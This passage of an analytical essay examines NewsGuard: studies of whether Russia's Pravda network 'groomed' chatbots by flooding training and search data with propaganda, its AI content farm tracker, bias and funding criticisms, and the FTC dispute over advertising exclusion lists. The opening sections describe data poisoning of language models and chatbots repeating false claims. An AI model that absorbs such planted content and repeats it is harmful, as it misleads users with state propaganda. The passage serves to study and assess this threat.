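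The sites seem to have few human readers. The Decoder cites an estimate of fewer than 1,000 daily visitors for one of them. NewsGuard argued in March 2025 that the network operated by trying to affect chatbots' answers "rather than by targeting human readers" (quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots*, 2025). NewsGuard had asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, and they repeated the false claims in 33% of their answers.

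Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure a few weeks later in *LLMs grooming or data voids*. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots, four times each from Manchester and four times each from Bern, which gave 416 answers.

| | NewsGuard | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Published March 2025 | 22 April 2025 |
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Material | 15 false stories from the Pravda network | 13 prompts: 5 from NewsGuard, 3 on widely debunked claims, 5 on obscure claims from Pravda sites |
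| Answers supporting the false claim | 33% | 5% |

Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing its full prompts or its rules for classifying answers. They also say it used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters and did not properly separate answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation. These objections are serious, and the 33% should not be read as the risk an ordinary user faces.

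But the 5% is not a reliable estimate of that risk either. It comes from only 13 prompts, each repeated 32 times, so a different choice of prompts could have changed it a lot. The timing may also have helped the chatbots, because NewsGuard's audit had received wide press coverage by late April. A chatbot with web search could have found articles debunking the claims in the five borrowed prompts.

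Alyukov and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot searching for such a topic may find only propaganda. As evidence, they report that all 34 answers citing Pravda sites came from NewsGuard's specific prompts or the researchers' own obscure ones, and none from the three prompts about widely debunked claims. Only four of the 34 used the Pravda link to support a false claim, though about a third of the others presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

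The differences between chatbots also count against a simple version of the grooming theory. Based on the study's rates, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 answers that supported a falsehood, but Copilot gave almost all the answers that cited Pravda. This is weaker evidence against grooming through training data, because a model could repeat a false story it learned in training without citing anything.

The two explanations are also more compatible than the dispute suggests. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) describes LLM grooming as an attempt to exploit data voids. Lawfare makes a similar point about Storm-1516, whose stories can spread so widely across fringe sites that AI systems find and summarise them. An invented story creates its own data void, because no reliable outlet has covered an event that never happened. The void then explains why the propaganda works, but not why someone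 published it. Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that data voids can be created artificially.

In a more recent test, chatbots debunked state propaganda from Russia, China and Iran about three quarters of the time. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), journalists and NewsGuard researchers tested six chatbots in July 2026. They asked two questions about each of 15 false stories, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true.

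This result is hard to compare with the earlier ones because NPR set a stricter standard, counting answers that were partly right but muddled as failures. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

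NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines, which neither of the 2025 studies did. The chatbots challenged false stories more often than the first page of search results did, although both linked to state-aligned sites at similar rates. The AI summaries above search results did worse than either, and Bing's summaries failed to debunk the stories most of the time. A chatbot may therefore be better than a search engine for checking a suspicious story.

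The test was not fully independent of NewsGuard, which chose the stories and supplied the fact-checks. Google also objected that such questions are rare in normal use. NPR classified the cited sites by their ties to governments, not by whether AI wrote them, so its results cannot be used to estimate how often AI content farms mislead chatbots.

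## Which criticisms of NewsGuard bear on the tracker?

Most criticism of NewsGuard concerns its scores for established news outlets. NewsGuard bases those scores on nine journalistic criteria, but it adds a site to the AI tracker based on how the site produces its text and whether the site discloses this to readers. A flaw in the scores therefore doesn't necessarily affect the tracker's count of AI sites, although the same company produces both.

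### Political bias

The Media Research Center, a conservative group that monitors the press, has published studies arguing that NewsGuard tends to give liberal outlets higher ratings, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Republican officials have made the same charge. James Comer, who chaired the House Oversight Committee, opened an investigation of NewsGuard in June 2024. That November, Brendan Carr, who now chairs the Federal Communications Commission, wrote to technology companies that NewsGuard was part of a "censorship cartel".

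A gap in average scores is weak evidence of bias, because it could also reflect real differences in how carefully the outlets work. The gap also depends on which outlets the researcher compares. Replying for NewsGuard, Brill and Crovitz (2026) point out in *Why We’ve Just Sued the Government* that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC, the *Washington Examiner* higher than the *Daily Beast*, and the *Daily Caller* higher than the *Daily Kos*. These pairs show that a conservative outlet can outscore a liberal one, but NewsGuard chose them, so its evidence also depends on the choice of outlets.

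In 2023, Hause Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that they generally correlated highly. Given that agreement, one company's politics probably can't explain most of the ranking. The experts could still share a bias, since many of them come from journalism, fact-checking or universities.

Sibarium complains more specifically that NewsGuard rates *China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, more than twice as reliable as the conservative outlet Newsmax. The comparison illustrates a limit of the scores, which combine several practices, including disclosure of ownership, and so do not directly measure how far an outlet serves a government. Sibarium also notes that Brill suggested in 2020 that the *New York Post*'s story about Hunter Biden's laptop was a "hoax". NewsGuard encouraged AI companies to use its ratings when training models, so any bias in the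 ratings could spread to chatbots.

NewsGuard has critics on the left as well. Consortium News, a left-wing site, sued it for defamation, and a federal court in New York dismissed the case in March 2025 without allowing the site to refile. NewsGuard's *Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand* (2026) cites the ruling's description of NewsGuard's criteria as "apolitical". The dismissal does not show that NewsGuard's ratings are right, nor does criticism from both sides prove that it is neutral.

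Bias is less likely to affect the tracker, because none of the criteria for an AI content farm concerns a site's politics and Pangram's software makes the first selection. NewsGuard's analysts still decide whether a site has real editors and how much AI text is "substantial", and they could be more lenient with outlets they like. Such bias might change the status of some partisan sites, but it is unlikely to explain thousands of entries, because many of the known farms publish celebrity gossip, finance or reworded news.

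NewsGuard's attribution of 358 sites to Storm-1516 depends more on its judgement. Linking a site to a state requires evidence about its operators, and NewsGuard has not published that evidence site by site.

### Government contracts

NewsGuard has also received money from the American government. The State Department's Global Engagement Center, which countered foreign propaganda, gave it $25,000 in 2020 to test its tools, and the Defense Department awarded it a contract worth about $750,000 in 2021. Critics argue that the government was paying a private company to suppress American news outlets, which the First Amendment forbids the government to do itself.

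Texas and two conservative outlets, The Daily Wire and The Federalist, sued the State Department in December 2023, arguing that it had funded and promoted rating tools that made the outlets lose readers and advertising. NewsGuard was not a defendant in that case. Consortium News sued both NewsGuard and the United States in a separate case, arguing that the company's work for the Pentagon made it an arm of the government.

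NewsGuard responds that the Pentagon paid for data on false stories spread by hostile states, not for ratings of American outlets. Both payments came before the tracker's first count in April 2023, so neither can have been for the tracker. They do show that NewsGuard has had a customer with a particular interest in Russian and Chinese operations, which gives it a reason to look for them and is relevant to the state-linked sites on the list. Researchers outside NewsGuard have also documented Storm-1516, so NewsGuard is not the only source of evidence that the operation exists, even if the count of its sites comes largely from NewsGuard.

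### A list that outsiders cannot check

The commercial objection applies directly to the tracker, because NewsGuard sells advertisers protection from the sites it counts, and has sold this kind of protection for years. The FTC's *Complaint* (2026) against three advertising groups quotes NewsGuard's marketing of "exclusion lists of untrustworthy sites".

A commercial interest would matter less if outsiders could check the list. For its ordinary ratings, NewsGuard publishes an explanation of how it applied each criterion, along with the publisher's comments, so anyone who disagrees can argue with the reasoning. It publishes no such explanation for most of the tracker's 3,749 sites. If NewsGuard listed a small news site by mistake, the owner might see advertising income fall without knowing why.

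There are reasonable arguments for keeping the list private. One, made by Manach, is that operators move once someone exposes them. NewsGuard also has a commercial reason, since advertisers would have little need to license a list they could download for free.

Researchers have some access to the company's data. Jula Lühring and colleagues analysed its ratings database in 2025 and found that the scores had been fairly stable since 2022. They warned other researchers against reducing the scores to a label of trustworthy or untrustworthy. But they studied the ratings of news sources, so their results don't show how accurately NewsGuard identifies AI content farms.

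NewsGuard could allow a check without giving away its product by letting independent researchers examine 200 randomly chosen sites from the list, with the evidence against each. This would reveal only about one site in 19. If the researchers found 10 mistakes, the error rate for the whole list would probably be between 3% and 9%. The check would show whether false positives or dead sites badly inflated the published total, but not how many farms NewsGuard had missed.

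### Do the labels change what people read?

Another criticism is that NewsGuard's ratings do little good even if they are accurate. The best test is a randomised trial that Kevin Aslett and colleagues published in 2022. They encouraged a random group of Americans to install NewsGuard's browser extension, which puts a symbol beside links in search results and social media feeds to show how reliable the source is. They surveyed 3,337 people and recorded the web browsing of 968 of them.

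After three weeks, Aslett and colleagues detected no average change in how much people read from unreliable sources. The labels also did not meaningfully change participants' belief in popular false claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The people who read the most misinformation may have switched to better sources, but the evidence for this was only suggestive.

The small average effect is not very surprising. Most people read little misinformation, so a label has few chances to change what they do. Three weeks may also be too short for people to learn to trust a new symbol.

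The trial did not measure whether NewsGuard counts AI content farms correctly, but its results suggest that warning readers about the sites would achieve little. Aslett and colleagues did not test the effect of excluding a site from advertising, which reduces the owner's income even if no reader changes their habits.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

The most consequential dispute is about advertising. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has been investigating whether advertisers and their agencies used lists from companies like NewsGuard to agree on websites where they would not advertise. Under American competition law, which the FTC enforces, a company may refuse to advertise on a website, but competitors may not agree to refuse together.

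On 20 May 2025 the FTC sent NewsGuard a civil investigative demand, which works like a subpoena. The demand had 31 parts and covered the period since January 2018. The FTC asked for records about NewsGuard's methods, finances and customers, including its communications with customers. NewsGuard produced 41,183 pages. In January 2026 FTC staff said only five parts were outstanding and narrowed four of those, but they continued to ask about customers. The next day NewsGuard petitioned the FTC to cancel the demand.

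According to the FTC's complaint, the six largest advertising groups began setting joint standards in 2018 for content that no brand should fund, and added "misinformation" as a category in 2022. The six handled about $81 billion of the $155 billion that went through American media buyers in 2023. In early 2022 one of them, IPG, told its rivals that it was avoiding any source that failed NewsGuard's rating. Another, Publicis, told them that NewsGuard's data could help exclude misinformation sites through its global exclusion list. The FTC argues that agencies should have competed to offer better and cheaper protection, and that their agreement deprived conservative publishers of advertising.

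These exchanges are evidence that rivals discussed their plans with one another. They do not show that NewsGuard organised an agreement, and the FTC did not make it a defendant. NewsGuard told the FTC that its share of the market for such tools was below 0.1%, according to Courthouse News Service's *Judge signals reluctance to block broad FTC probe NewsGuard calls retaliation*. A company that small is an unlikely leader of a boycott, although it can have a large influence if agencies with half the market use its lists.

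NewsGuard says the FTC's investigation is retaliation for its ratings. In November 2024, two months before he became the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson wrote that the company had "led collusive ad-boycotts" against conservative media. The FTC rejected NewsGuard's petition to quash its civil investigative demand in March 2026. In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, Ferguson described his earlier remarks as ordinary statements about enforcement priorities. He also pointed out that the FTC had sent 17 such demands, including to trade associations and advocacy groups that had not published the same things as NewsGuard.

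Ferguson's best argument is the number of demands, which suggests that the FTC would have investigated the industry anyway. It does not explain why NewsGuard received one or why NewsGuard's was so broad. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked a similar demand to Media Matters, a progressive media watchdog, finding that it was probably retaliation. The FTC has appealed.

NewsGuard has stronger evidence in the FTC's conditions for the merger of Omnicom and IPG. The first version, in June 2025, barred the merged company from agreeing to direct advertising according to publishers' political views. According to NewsGuard's petition, Newsmax then objected that this would not cover NewsGuard. The final order of 26 September also barred agreements based on views about whether news is true or on "journalistic standards or ethics" set by a third party, which closely describes NewsGuard's ratings.

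Ferguson acknowledges that the FTC changed the text after comments from Newsmax and others, but says it did so to prevent collusion more effectively. He notes that the order does not name NewsGuard and applies to every company of its kind. Yet the order also stops Omnicom from choosing such ratings independently, which is not collusion. The FTC argues that a merger leaves fewer competitors and makes future collusion easier. This may justify some restrictions, but it does not explain very well why an agency should be barred from using a rating that none of its rivals use.

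### The lawsuit and the appeal

NewsGuard sued the FTC on 6 February 2026. FIRE (2026), the free speech organisation representing NewsGuard, argued that the FTC had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against NewsGuard and by imposing the merger condition, and that the demand for records was also an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment.

On 15 April the FTC and eight states settled with three more advertising groups, Dentsu, WPP and Publicis, on terms much like Omnicom's. The groups admitted no wrongdoing, so no court has tested the FTC's account of what they did. The next day the FTC withdrew its demand to NewsGuard, saying the settlements had made it unnecessary. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings* reports that NewsGuard thought this made matters worse, because more agencies now had to avoid its services.

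Judge Dabney Friedrich then refused to issue a preliminary injunction, which would have protected NewsGuard while the case continued. According to one of NewsGuard's lawyers, she found that the company had not shown irreparable harm, meaning damage that winning the case later could not repair. She left NewsGuard free to ask again and did not settle whether the FTC had retaliated.

NewsGuard's evidence of harm has been uneven. In its January petition, it said the legal costs of the demand exceeded 28% of its revenue from advertising services. Its lawyer later told Friedrich that the figure was over 30% of *total* revenue, which would be a much heavier burden. He also said that several advertising companies had backed out of contracts. His claim that NewsGuard now reported only on foreign misinformation seems to conflict with its March 2026 announcement, which named American brands whose ads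 had appeared beside the false Coca-Cola story.

NewsGuard appealed, and its lawyers argued the case before a federal appeals court in Washington on 6 October 2026. Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders* reports that the judges again asked what harm the company had suffered. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

The case is about NewsGuard's ratings, but its outcome could also affect the tracker. If NewsGuard loses advertising customers, it may have less money for analysts, and its count of AI-generated news sites could grow more slowly even if the actual number of sites doesn't fall.

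### Can agencies still avoid AI content farms?

The orders stop agencies from relying on lists based on "Covered Bases", which include political views, views about the truth of news, and third-party journalistic standards. They exempt "fraudulent content" without defining it, and they do not mention AI content farms. The table shows the likely effect on an agency that wants to exclude a site.

| Reason for excluding the site | Likely effect of the orders |
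|---|---|
| Low NewsGuard reliability score | Prohibited |
| False or misleading news | Prohibited, unless the content counts as fraudulent |
| Undisclosed AI text | Unclear |
| Fake local newspaper run by Storm-1516 | Probably allowed as fraudulent content |
| Any of these, at an advertiser's express request | Allowed |

An agency could argue that the AI list is allowed because its criteria do not depend on whether a site is conservative or whether its stories are true. Many farms also invent reporters, which could make their content fraudulent. But human oversight and honest disclosure closely resemble journalistic standards, and NewsGuard is the third party that sets them. An agency would have a stronger argument if it excluded sites only because a detector had found mostly AI text, since that criterion concerns how the text was produced. But it would then lose the analysts' check for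 real newsrooms and false positives.

Advertisers themselves can still use the list. The FTC's *Decision and Order* lets Omnicom apply a list that a client has expressly requested, but forbids it to offer that client's list to another client. The FTC's *Final Order and Stipulated Permanent Injunction as to GroupM Worldwide LLC* (2026), which covers WPP's media business, is slightly looser. It does not cover purchases made by automated buying platforms, and WPP can keep working with a platform that has its own ordinary policies on which sites to exclude. A platform such as The Trade Desk could therefore probably keep blocking AI content farms. The law firm Proskauer considers the orders for Dentsu and Publicis materially identical to WPP's.

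All four orders apply only in the United States and last for ten years. If agencies' lawyers read the orders cautiously, advertisers that have never heard of AI content farms may keep paying for ads on them, though advertisers that know about these sites can ask their agencies to avoid them.
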